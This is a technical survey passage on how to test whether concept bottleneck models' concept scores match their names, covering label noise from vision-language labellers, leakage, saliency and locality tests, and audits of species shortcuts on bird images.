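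## Checking concept scores against true labels and human judgement

The basic way to catch a swapped or mistaken concept name is to measure how well each score predicts the known concept values of images kept out of training.

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if no other setting of its weights would predict the true concepts better on the task's images. By this definition, a faithful layer can still often be wrong if the backbone's features hold too little information about a concept.

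### A label predictor that cannot adapt

A learned label predictor can hide mistakes in the concept layer because it adjusts to whatever scores it receives. If the score named "red" actually responds to blue objects, the predictor learns weights that suit blue objects, and the model still predicts the correct class. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore also tested their models with a fixed label predictor, which applies the true rule linking concepts to classes. The fixed predictor uses the "red" score as evidence of red, so a misnamed score leads to wrong answers.

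This test needs a task with a known rule, so it uses Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. A random guess has a 1 in 36 chance of being right. The backbone had already learned to recognise objects in pictures containing several of them. It stayed frozen while the concept layers learned from different images and labels.

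| What the concept layer learned from | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Task accuracy, learned predictor | Task accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Pictures in which at least one object has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns unlike the task's images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
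| The task's images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| The task's images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| The task's images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| The task's images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The first four rows are post-hoc CBMs, the next three are Label-free CBMs and the last is a VLG-CBM. DINOv3 is a newer image model that can also match images with phrases. With a learned label predictor, all eight look almost perfect. With the true rule instead, their accuracy ranges from 4% to 100%.

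Concept accuracy also ranks some of these models misleadingly. The second model gets only 70% of concept values right but 99% of classes, probably because its cut-offs are wrong for pictures of a single object while its scores still rank the concepts correctly. Wrong cut-offs would not affect a rule that picks the highest-scoring colour, shape and texture. The model's concept directions support this explanation, since their average cosine similarity to directions learned from the task's own images is 0.97.

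The Grounding DINO model has the opposite problem, as it predicts 85% of concepts correctly but almost no classes. If its errors were independent and equally common for every concept, it would get an object's shape, colour and texture all right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), so its errors must fall mostly on the concepts that matter for each image. An object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any picture. With ten concepts, for example, seven would be absent, and a model that always answered "absent" would be 70% accurate but unable to identify any object.

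Similarity between directions can also be misleading. The model trained on randomly flipped labels predicts 98% of the concept values correctly, but its directions have an average similarity of only 0.02 to the reference directions. Two directions in a large feature space can be almost at right angles and still produce matching predictions on the images that actually occur.

Few real tasks have a known rule for predicting the label from the concepts. One exception is the early warning score for hospital patients that Havasi and colleagues used. For other tasks, the nearest substitute is Koh and colleagues' independent training, in which the label predictor learns its rule from data but can't adapt to the concept layer's mistakes.

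A model can pass this test and still leak information. When the concept layer learned from the task's own images, applying the true rule gave the right answer every time, but a separate measure showed that the learned label predictor was using information beyond the named concepts.

### Concepts learned from unlike images

Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse two failures, one of which occurs when a concept layer learns from images unlike those in the task. Post-hoc CBMs risk this because their example images can come from another collection. "Striped" means the same thing for a zebra and for a drawn square, but the backbone may represent the two differently. A boundary that separates striped from plain animals may then fail on squares. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the inputs without a change in what the labels mean.

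Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a result from the theory of learning across domains, which limits how much damage the shift can do:

error on task images ≤ error on concept images + ½ × divergence + sampling allowance + shared error

The shared error is what the best single concept layer would get wrong on the two collections combined. To estimate the divergence, they train a simple classifier to predict which collection an example came from, using the backbone's features. If its error rate is ε, the divergence is about 2 × (1 − 2ε). A classifier that can only guess has an ε of 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0. An error rate of 10% gives 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the limit. A perfect classifier adds 1, and the limit then allows any result, since the error on a yes-or-no concept can't exceed 1.

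The divergence is more useful for ranking collections of example images, and a builder can compute it without concept labels for the task. Its correlation with the actual change in concept error was above 0.9 across pairs of the Elements collections, and above 0.85 with photographs from the bird dataset and Broden.

The bird result needs some caution because part of the correlation may come from a shortcut. To imitate a builder who has no labelled examples from the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues took the images with a concept from one collection and the images without it from the other. A concept layer can do well on such training data by recognising which collection an image came from, and the easier that is, the larger the divergence. Using one collection for both kinds of example, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with their image pairs, avoids this shortcut.

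They also treat the shared error as negligible because they assume each concept means the same thing in both collections. That assumption is doubtful for the birds, where they matched "upperparts" in one dataset to "body" in the other. Even with identical definitions, a linear layer might be unable to detect the concept in both collections at once. A low divergence therefore doesn't guarantee accurate concept scores, and it seems wise to label at least a small sample of the task's own images.

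### Label errors that cancel and label errors that do not

The other failure can occur when a vision-language model such as CLIP supplies the labels, even if the concept layer learns from the right images. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the number of wrong labels matters less than whether the errors follow a pattern in the image features.

During training, each image pushes the weight between a feature and a concept by

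(label − predicted probability) × feature value

During training, a wrong "yes" label adds the feature's value to the push on that feature's weight, and a wrong "no" subtracts it. Suppose the concept is "boat", and one feature is 1 for images with water and 0 for the rest. If ten water images have a wrong "yes" and ten have a wrong "no", the errors cancel. If the labeller instead marks "boat" on 20 water images that have no boat, the errors add 20. Training then raises the weight of water, and the "boat" score starts to respond to water. Adding more images mislabelled in the same way makes the mistake more certain, because their errors all push in the same direction.

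In general, a concept layer trained on imperfect labels is still the best one for the true labels if

the average of (given label − true label) × feature value = 0

for every concept and every feature. The proof covers linear concept layers trained with a standard loss, such as cross-entropy, until they reach the lowest possible loss. The condition holds if the labels are perfect, or if the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the backbone's activations.

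Randomly flipped yes-or-no labels do not quite meet this condition. A flip can only turn a true "yes" into "no" or a true "no" into "yes", so the errors depend on the concept and on any feature that predicts it. If 25% of labels are flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images that have the concept and 0.25 for those that don't. Both averages are still on the correct side of 0.5, so a layer trained on enough such labels can learn the right boundary, though its predictions will be less confident than they should be. In the Elements experiment, the layer predicted 98% of the true concept values after training on labels that were only 75% correct.

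With CLIP's labels, by contrast, the layer predicted only 56% of the true concept values correctly, and applying the true rule to those predictions got only 54% of the classes right. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but often failed to detect other concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this to its training on natural photographs, which look nothing like geometric shapes on a white background. The 4% result therefore shows how badly a detector can fail outside its usual domain while the finished model's accuracy stays near 100%, but it does not estimate how VLG-CBM performs on photographs.

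The average absolute correlation between each concept's label errors and each backbone activation measures how systematic the errors are. It was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. By this measure alone, Grounding DINO is the best labeller and DINOv3 the worst, the reverse of their order under the true rule.

A correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, so two labellers can have the same correlation even if one is wrong on 5% of images and the other on 50%. Correlation also ignores any constant error, such as a similarity score that is 0.2 too high for every image. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose using the correlation together with the size of the errors. The three averages are also so close that their order means little.

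They also compared labels for the first 50 bird concepts with human annotations. Errors from all three labellers were correlated with the backbone's activations, so the pattern is not limited to drawn shapes. Some of these apparent errors may be the annotators' mistakes, though.

Computing these correlations requires true labels for at least a sample of images, and anyone with those labels can measure concept accuracy directly. The correlations are mainly useful for diagnosis, since they can show which features the errors vary with.

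### Foundation-model labels compared with human labels

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared labels from three pretrained models with human annotations on more realistic data. They used the bird photographs, with 112 concepts, and celebrity portraits, with 39. A third dataset, Shapes3D, has 42 concepts for the colours, sizes and shapes in computer-rendered rooms that each contain one object. All the methods had to use the same concept list, because phrases that a language model invents have no human labels to compare with.

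Precision is the share of a labeller's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Debole and colleagues report macro averages, which stop common outcomes from dominating rare ones:

| Precision / recall | Shapes3D | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

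LLaVA is a model that answers questions about images, and here it was asked whether each concept was present. CLIP gives similarity scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so Debole and colleagues used some of the true labels to set its cut-offs. The other two did not have this advantage.

The labels are worst for the rendered rooms, although colours and simple shapes are surely familiar to all three models. Debole and colleagues suspect that the images' artificial look is the cause, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did for Elements. Some of the disagreement on the portraits may not come from labelling errors, because the human labels include "attractive" and "big nose", which people would also disagree about.

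Grounding DINO's high precision on birds is the exception. It seems surprising because GPT-4.1, a stronger model, agreed with at most 74% of human annotations of bird attributes in De Santis and colleagues' test. VLG-CBM normally has the detector search each photograph only for phrases listed for the species shown. If Debole and colleagues kept that step and took the lists from the voted species labels, the detector could hardly have marked a concept labelled absent. The high precision would then come from the lists rather than the detector's ability to recognise birds' features.

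They then trained bottleneck models on the labels and compared them with an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on human labels. The models often did well on the task even when their concept scores matched the human labels poorly. In Shapes3D, the task is to tell whether the object is a red pill, which depends on two of the concepts, "red object" and "pill shaped object". Label-free CBM reached an F1 score of 0.96 on this task, close to the 0.99 of the model trained on human labels. But its average concept AUC was only 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the model trained on human labels.

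These AUC figures are hard to interpret. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5, but many are far below that. Taken literally, the scores would rank images backwards for most concepts, which seems unlikely to happen with several methods on all three datasets. The figures are safer for comparing models than as absolute measures. In that comparison, the model with human labels had the most accurate concepts on every dataset, and VLG-CBM came fairly close on birds, with 0.79 against 0.91.

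Concept scores trained on machine labels also tended to mix concepts. For example, Label-free CBM's score for "green object" also carried information about green floors, green walls and lime-coloured objects. Debole and colleagues measure this by predicting each true concept from all the scores and checking whether each score is useful for only one concept. On this measure, 1 means complete separation. On Shapes3D, the model with human labels reached 0.99, and none of the others exceeded 0.28.

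Human labels did not prevent leakage, however. To measure it, the researchers start with the concepts least related to the answer and gradually add the rest. At each step they train one classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's scores, and record how much better the second performs. On the celebrity portraits, where the task is to predict gender, leakage on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.41 for the model with human labels and between 0.42 and 0.99 for the others. On birds it was 0.10 or less for every model, and highest for the one with human labels. A model that often gets the answer wrong tends to score low on this measure, so a low score is reassuring only if the model is also accurate at the task.

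Debole and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are not yet an accurate substitute for high-quality expert annotation. They tested labellers that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they acknowledge that larger ones might do better. But anyone using a newer labeller would still have to check its labels on the task's own images, since the same labeller can be good on one dataset and very poor on another.

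### Common states and rare ones

Overall concept accuracy can fail to show what a model has learned, even when the human labels are good. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) built a concept bottleneck that assesses pain in sheep from photographs of their faces. Its eight concepts come from a clinical scale that describes the ears, eyes and nose. For example, an eye is either open or partly closed, and a partly closed eye is a sign of pain.

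The model identified the correct state for 80.1% of the annotated regions of the sheep's faces. Always choosing the most common state for each region would have been right 86.9% of the time, because most of the sheep were not in pain and so most regions were in their normal state. These common normal states inflate concept accuracy, as common "absent" labels do on the bird dataset.

| State | Cases | Share of that region's cases | Recall |
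|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat | 762 | 87.0% | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 80 | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 34 | 3.9% | 32.4% |
| Eye open | 629 | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Eye partly closed | 104 | 14.2% | 58.7% |
| Nose in a shallow U | 296 | 89.2% | 24.3% |
| Nose in a shallow V | 35 | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Nose in an extended V | 1 | 0.3% | 0% |

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán argue that the model gives up a little accuracy on common states to detect the rare ones that indicate pain. But the table suggests that the total is low because it combines two useful sets of concepts, for ears and eyes, with a nearly useless set for noses. Multiplying cases by recall shows that the model was right for about 91% of ears and 92% of eyes, better than always choosing the most common state. It was right for only about 26% of noses, whereas always answering "shallow U" would have been right for 89%.

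They recommend reporting each concept's recall next to its base rate (how often the concept occurs), and summarise recall with balanced recall, the plain average over concepts. Their model's balanced recall was 56.3%, leaving out the nose state that occurs only once, compared with 42.9% for always choosing the most common state.

Recall is hard to interpret without precision. The model found 37.1% of the shallow-V noses, which Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán count as 3.5 times the base rate, but a model that answered "shallow V" for a random 37.1% of all noses would find just as many. This model also assigned a V shape to about 224 of the 296 shallow-U noses, so its recall for V shapes means little. For the eyes, the table is enough to calculate precision because they have only two states. The model called about 77 eyes partly closed and was right about 61 of them, a precision of 79%.

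For each concept, a useful report gives the number of true cases, the base rate, precision and recall. The number of cases matters because some concepts are too rare to test. The most severe state, a nose in an extended V, occurs only once among 1,941 annotated regions, so any score for that concept would rest on little evidence.

The model used that concept anyway. In a sample of twelve images, it labelled six of the eleven noses as an extended V, though all were a shallow U. All six came from sheep that the model classified as pain-free, and the extended-V score counted towards that classification. A farmer reading the explanation would see a severely tense muzzle listed as a reason to think the sheep was comfortable. The score apparently detects something common in pain-free sheep, even though its name describes a sign of pain.

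Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also trained the model without concept labels. It still computed each score by comparing a facial region with a frozen text embedding of its clinical phrase, and it still predicted the pain level from those scores alone. Agreement with the true pain level hardly changed. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect and always answering "no pain" scores 0, was 0.528 without concept labels and 0.524 with them. Concept accuracy, however, fell from 80.1% to 10.9% without the labels. Computing a score from a phrase's embedding therefore did not ensure that the score matched the phrase's meaning, and only the comparison with concept labels showed this.

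### What human ratings can establish

Where no concept labels exist, people can judge the concepts directly. Yang and colleagues did this for LaBo in 2022. For 20 classes from each dataset, they had three Mechanical Turk workers rate each of the five concepts with the largest weights for the class.

Factuality tests whether GPT-3 described a class correctly. Raters saw a phrase and ten images of the class it was supposed to describe, and selected the images that it fitted. This test does not involve the concept score. Groundability tests whether the images with the highest concept scores match the phrase, so raters instead saw the ten images that CLIP scored highest for it.

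For phrases chosen by Yang and colleagues' selection formula, raters selected an average of 24.0% of the images for factuality and 14.1% for groundability across eleven datasets. For phrases chosen at random from GPT-3's output, factuality was about the same, at 22.8%, but groundability was higher, at 22.5%, even though the formula's phrases were better for classification. Yang and colleagues suggest that the formula selects more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images.

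The pattern varied by dataset. On ImageNet, the formula improved both measures, and GPT-3's phrases did better than text from Wikipedia or WordNet. On skin lesions, the formula raised groundability slightly, from 17.2% to 18.8%. But the raters there were not dermatologists, so their answers show whether a phrase makes sense to a layperson and are weak evidence about whether CLIP detected the feature.

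Groundability can be low for a good concept score and high for a poor one. If only two images in a dataset show a concept, groundability can't exceed 20%, even for a perfect score, because the other eight images in the top ten can't show it. If 300 images show a white belly and the score is high for only ten of them, groundability is 100% even though the score misses 97% of the cases.

Later studies also mostly showed people the top images. In their 2024 study of DN-CBM, Rao and colleagues asked raters separately about a unit's consistency and its name. This is an improvement because raters can then report that a unit is consistent but misnamed. Alshami and colleagues used their 2026 ratings to check measures of whether a unit has several meanings. Such ratings can support a claim that a unit is consistent, but not that its name is right.

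Participants in Bogani and colleagues' decision-support study had a task closer to real use, but they left about two thirds of the model's wrong concept values for sparrows unchanged. The fact that a person saw the model's answer and did not object is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

In a more demanding test, raters would see images from the whole range of a concept's scores, in random order and without the scores, and say whether each one shows the concept. With enough images, their answers would give precision and recall, including for the middling scores that a label predictor also uses. Several people should rate each image, since a score can't be expected to match a concept that raters disagree about.

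## Checking which evidence in the image a concept responds to

A score for "white belly" can match its label on every test photograph without depending on the belly, because the voted labels let a network infer every concept from the species. To check whether the score depends on the belly, a tester has to trace it back to the pixels that influenced it, or change part of the picture and compute the score again.

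### Tracing a score back to pixels

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used saliency maps to highlight the pixels that most affect each concept's score. The simplest kind of map measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score. In bird models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, although the models had predicted these concepts correctly on the images shown.

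The maps were no better for independently trained models than for jointly trained ones, so training the concept layer without the answer doesn't ensure grounding, although it does prevent much of the leakage. On the knee x-rays, Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with only one concept each. A predictor given that concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 in the arthritis grade, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single score carried far more information about the grade than the concept did. Independently trained models had about the same error as the predictor given the true value.

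*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a model shown a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow did not rely on the bill when it predicted that the bill was shorter than the head. Concepts with similar scores also tended to have similar maps, perhaps because the scores all depended on the same cues to the species.

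Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to concept bottlenecks, so a misplaced map could come from the saliency method rather than the model. Removing the evidence from the image is a more direct test. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) show an image of a bird to which a model gave an 86.4% probability of "gray forehead". A saliency map highlighted the underside of the bird, and the probability was still 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the image.

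For a broader test, Huang and colleagues drew a box of fixed size around the peak of each concept's map and checked whether the box contained the annotated body part. Standard models did poorly, which the researchers blame on average pooling, a common step that averages the features from all positions in the image into one list before the network predicts any concept.

### Changing pixels outside the part

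Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels needed to predict it, such as the tail for "tail colour". A concept's score respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect the score. They test this in three ways.

In the harshest test, an algorithm searches for the changes outside a concept's region that shift the concept's score most. Raman and colleagues applied it to drawings with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so a network gained nothing by using one to predict another. Every network reached perfect concept accuracy, but the search still shifted the scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In seven-layer networks, the shift exceeded 0.9. Adding layers made the scores less stable even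 when the number of weights stayed the same.

This proves that the wrong pixels can affect a score, not that they usually do, because the search can produce patterns that never occur in real images. Blacking out a shape is a milder change. In a seven-layer network, blacking out the right shape changed the score by 0.50, and blacking out a different one changed it by only 0.05. (The paper's caption says that it omits this test for the drawings, although the table includes the results, so these two figures need some caution.)

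Another test looks for two real images that have the same value for a concept but very different scores for it. The difference in scores shrank when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. In photographs, though, one white belly may be in shadow and another in sunlight, so the difference may come from the belly itself.

Raman and colleagues also blacked out parts of birds and whole objects in COCO's everyday scenes. They compared the effect of hiding the part or object that a concept names with the effect of hiding a different one:

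| Average change in concept score | Birds, named part hidden | Birds, other part hidden | COCO, named object hidden | COCO, other object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The average in the first column includes concepts that are absent from the image, whose scores should stay near 0 whatever the tester hides, so a small change is not in itself a failure. But a grounded score should change more when the named part is hidden, and on birds the difference is negligible for every model. In one example, hiding a bird's tail did not change the prediction of its tail colour. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models infer such colours from the head or body.

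They recommend embedding and probabilistic models, partly because the search on the drawings shifted these models' scores less. The table gives reason to doubt that advice, because on birds these scores hardly change when the named part disappears. Their stability may only mean that they respond little to any part of the image, including irrelevant pixels.

Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts make such shortcuts possible. Suppose a predictor has s clues from other concepts. Each clue occurs in at least a share β of images and, when it occurs, gives the right value for the missing concept with probability at least 1 − α. The predictor's error is then at most

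α + (1 − β)^s

With ten clues that each occur in 30% of images and are right 95% of the time, the error rate is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08, so the predictor would be about 92% accurate without using the concept's own region. The second term is the chance that no clue occurs, assuming the clues occur independently, which is unrealistic for birds. With voted labels, this calculation is unnecessary because a predictor that recognises the species can infer every concept label.

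### A blue jay with a yellow crown

If concept scores depend on the species, they should be wrong when a bird's features differ from what is usual for its species. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic pictures for *SUB*, each showing a familiar species with one feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures together from the same random noise, using one prompt for the unusual jay and another for any bird with a yellow crown. At each early step, the method averages the two pictures' updates wherever they are similar, which helps to give the jay its yellow crown. It gradually stops averaging so that the pictures can develop separately, then discards the second one. A model that answers questions about images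 selected the best tenth of the pictures, and people checked samples and removed unreliable combinations of bird and feature.

The test asks whether a model predicts the new feature, and whether it still predicts the one that is no longer there:

| | New feature predicted | Removed feature still predicted | Concept accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, voted labels | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
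| Joint, voted labels | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent, per-image labels | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint, per-image labels | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The first two columns show that both models trained on voted labels predicted the missing feature more often than the visible one. For one edited jay, a model output exactly the concept values of an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detects the new feature less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. That result is less informative than the comparison between the two columns, because a model that rarely predicts any concept would also score below 50%.

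Alshami and colleagues ran the same test on six models for their benchmark. The models predicted the new feature in 28% to 34% of pictures and the removed one in 39% to 50%, and all six predicted the removed feature more often than the new one. The embedding model among them did no better than the others, at 33% and 48%. The better result in the table may therefore be due to how Bader and colleagues trained their embedding model, which was also unusually inaccurate on ordinary photographs.

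CLIP and similar models have a milder version of the problem. Bader and colleagues had them choose either one feature from a group, such as crown colours, or "none". The best of six models chose the new feature in 46.8% of pictures, compared with 92.4% for people. The six models chose the removed feature in 18% to 27% of pictures. A language-defined concept scored by such a model may therefore also depend on the species.

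Generated pictures differ from photographs in ways that could cause errors in any model. That might explain why models miss a yellow crown, but it doesn't easily explain why they predict a blue one instead. However, the test can't identify which pixels caused the mistake.

### How much attribution falls on the right part

Attribution methods, such as saliency maps, assign each pixel a value for how much it contributed to a score. Alshami and colleagues divide the total positive attribution inside the region annotated for a concept by the total positive attribution in the whole image. A result of 100% means that all the positive attribution lies inside the annotated region.

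They compared three attribution methods. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from one of the network's late layers. Guided Grad-CAM combines that map with finer detail about individual pixels. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by how sensitive the score is to that pixel.

| Positive attribution inside the region, range over six models | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
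| Grad-CAM | 26–40% | 11–17% | 6–7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 53–68% | 20–23% | 8–10% |
| Input × Gradient | 22–29% | 11–12% | 5–6% |

On the bird dataset, whether most of the evidence appears to lie inside or outside the annotated regions depends on the method. The method also changes which model looks best. The Minimal CBM ranks last on birds by both versions of Grad-CAM but ties for first by Input × Gradient. Across the six models, the bird rankings from Input × Gradient have a correlation of −0.03 with those from either of the other methods. Six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the result gives no reason to trust a ranking from a single method.

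Alshami and colleagues conclude that grounding is weak whichever method they use. The low percentages on the two part-level datasets seem to support this, but they also depend on the size of the regions. If attribution were spread evenly over the image, a region's percentage would equal the share of the image it covers. A result of 6% would therefore be poor for a part that covers 20% of the image, but three times the even-spread value for a part that covers 2%. Reporting each region's area next to its attribution would make the figures easier to interpret.

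### What the bird labels can support

Saralajew and colleagues audited concept bottleneck models on the bird dataset to find where their accuracy comes from. They caution against treating results from this one dataset as an estimate for concept bottleneck models in general.

They first compared the voted labels with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that workers were certain about raises agreement to just 84% and discards almost half of the pairs. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked a feature as present but the voted label for the species was "absent". In the rest, the voted label was "present" but the worker had not marked the feature, often because the part was out of view.

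Saralajew and colleagues infer that a model which followed the evidence in each photograph would agree with the voted labels only about 82% of the time. If so, a model with 95% concept accuracy must be using cues to the species. Many models probably do use such cues, but 82% is not a firm limit, because a worker's mistake also counts as a disagreement. In the audit, standard and embedding models trained on per-image labels matched the per-image labels of test photographs about 80% of the time but the voted labels 84% of the time. Training may have averaged out some of the workers' mistakes, or these models may also have recognised the species.

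The researchers then estimated how well the true concepts in a photograph can identify the bird's species. They trained several classifiers to predict the species from only the workers' yes-or-no answers for the 112 concepts. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, whereas the voted labels identify every species. Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% figure as a noisy reference rather than a ceiling, because annotation mistakes lower it and yes-or-no answers leave out gradations visible in the photograph. An accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't prove that a model's concepts are ungrounded, but the annotated concepts alone can't account for it.

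### Predicting the species from the scores

Saralajew and colleagues test whether the extra accuracy comes through the concept scores by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on a finished model's outputs. If a probe given only the concept scores is less accurate than the model, the model may be using information that the scores don't contain.

| Species accuracy | Model's own answer | Probe on scores | Probe on thresholded scores | Probe on embeddings |
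|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, voted labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Standard joint model, voted labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Embedding model, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Standard joint model, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The embedding model passes on a vector for each concept. The probe on its scores falls 7 points short of the model's accuracy with voted labels and 15 points short with per-image labels. A probe on the vectors recovers all or nearly all of that accuracy, so the missing information is in the vectors, where a person who inspects only the scores can't see it.

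The label predictor in a standard model receives only concept scores, so the model's gaps of 3.6 points and 1 point can't come from a side channel. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because the label predictor is trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe learns from fixed scores. Such training differences might also explain a few points of the embedding model's 7-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

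The scores also contain a lot of information about the species. Predicting species from the thresholded scores of the standard model trained on per-image labels gave 52.1% accuracy, well above the 37.5% from the workers' own answers. Using hard (thresholded) concepts therefore doesn't keep species information out of the scores. If a model tends to make the same mistakes on every photograph of a species, those mistakes help to identify the species.

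### Limiting each score to a small patch

The next step in the audit is to find out how this information gets into the scores. Saralajew and colleagues consider four design choices: how much of the image each feature covers, whether concepts share the same features, whether the overall size of the features can raise a score, and whether species labels help train the concept layer.

They built several models that differ in some of these choices. Each model compares a learned vector for the concept with the features at every position in the image and uses the highest cosine similarity as the concept score. ResNet50, a common image network, lets each feature draw on most or all of the image. BagNet restricts each feature to a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide of the 224-pixel-wide image. A linear probe on the frozen scores then predicts the species.

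| Backbone | Features for each concept | Training | Concept accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concept labels only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Separate | Concept labels only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Separate | Concept labels only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Separate | Concept labels only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
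| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concept labels only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Shared | Concept labels only | 77.2% | 20.6% |

All these models use voted labels. Limiting each score to a 33-pixel patch cut probe accuracy from 72% to 43%, so much of the species information in the ResNet50 scores seems to come from a wider area. Joint training then raised probe accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. This is direct evidence that training for the answer can add species information to the scores and make them worse measures of their concepts, even when each score depends on a small patch.

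The effect of patch size is less clear. Small patches can cut off a shape or pattern, which makes the concept harder to detect. The average concept AUC fell from 92.9% with ResNet50 to 83.2% with 33-pixel patches, and less accurate concepts would lower probe accuracy even without any shortcut. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the backbone may alter more than the patch size and that they did not test every combination of choices. For example, the set includes no jointly trained ResNet50. They therefore present the results as evidence of where species information enters, without claiming an exact breakdown of its sources.

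Sharing features between concepts lowered both accuracies. With cosine similarity, the features at one position can match two concepts only if the concepts' learned vectors are similar, so concepts that occur in the same patch compete.

A separate experiment tested the effect of feature size, because all the models in the table use cosine similarity, which ignores size. In a standard model, images with larger features tended to have many very high concept scores at once. Removing the effect of size from both the features and the concept weights lowered concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but cut task accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that size carries information about the species. But the change also confines the scores to a narrow range, which may make them harder for a label predictor to use.

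The most restricted model, with separate features, 33-pixel patches and no joint training, had a probe accuracy of 43% with voted labels and 25% with per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues consider both figures close to the 37% reference. The comparison is loose, especially for the 43%, because the reference comes from per-image labels. Being close to the reference also doesn't mean that the species information comes from the right parts of the bird.

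### The head as a stand-in for the body

The most restricted model lets researchers find the exact patch behind each score without an attribution method. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch was within about 34 pixels of the point marking the named part. They counted only cases where the concept was present, the worker was fairly sure of it, the model predicted it and the part was visible.

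| Patch close to the named part | Voted labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When labels were set by majority vote for each species, the model often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. A bird's head is highly distinctive, so a patch of head can predict the species' belly label better than a patch of belly can. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because they vary with what each worker marked in the photograph.

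The measure favours the head because the points marked there lie close together. A patch at the eye may also count as correct for the crown and the forehead, while a patch that shows the belly may be more than 34 pixels from the belly's single point. This could exaggerate the difference between head and body, but it doesn't explain why the labels change the results so much.

Another test used pairs of concepts that apply the same description to different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat. With voted labels, the patch was closer to the named part than to the other 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With per-image labels, this rose only to 57%, so even combining better labels with small patches did not reliably make a score depend on the right part.

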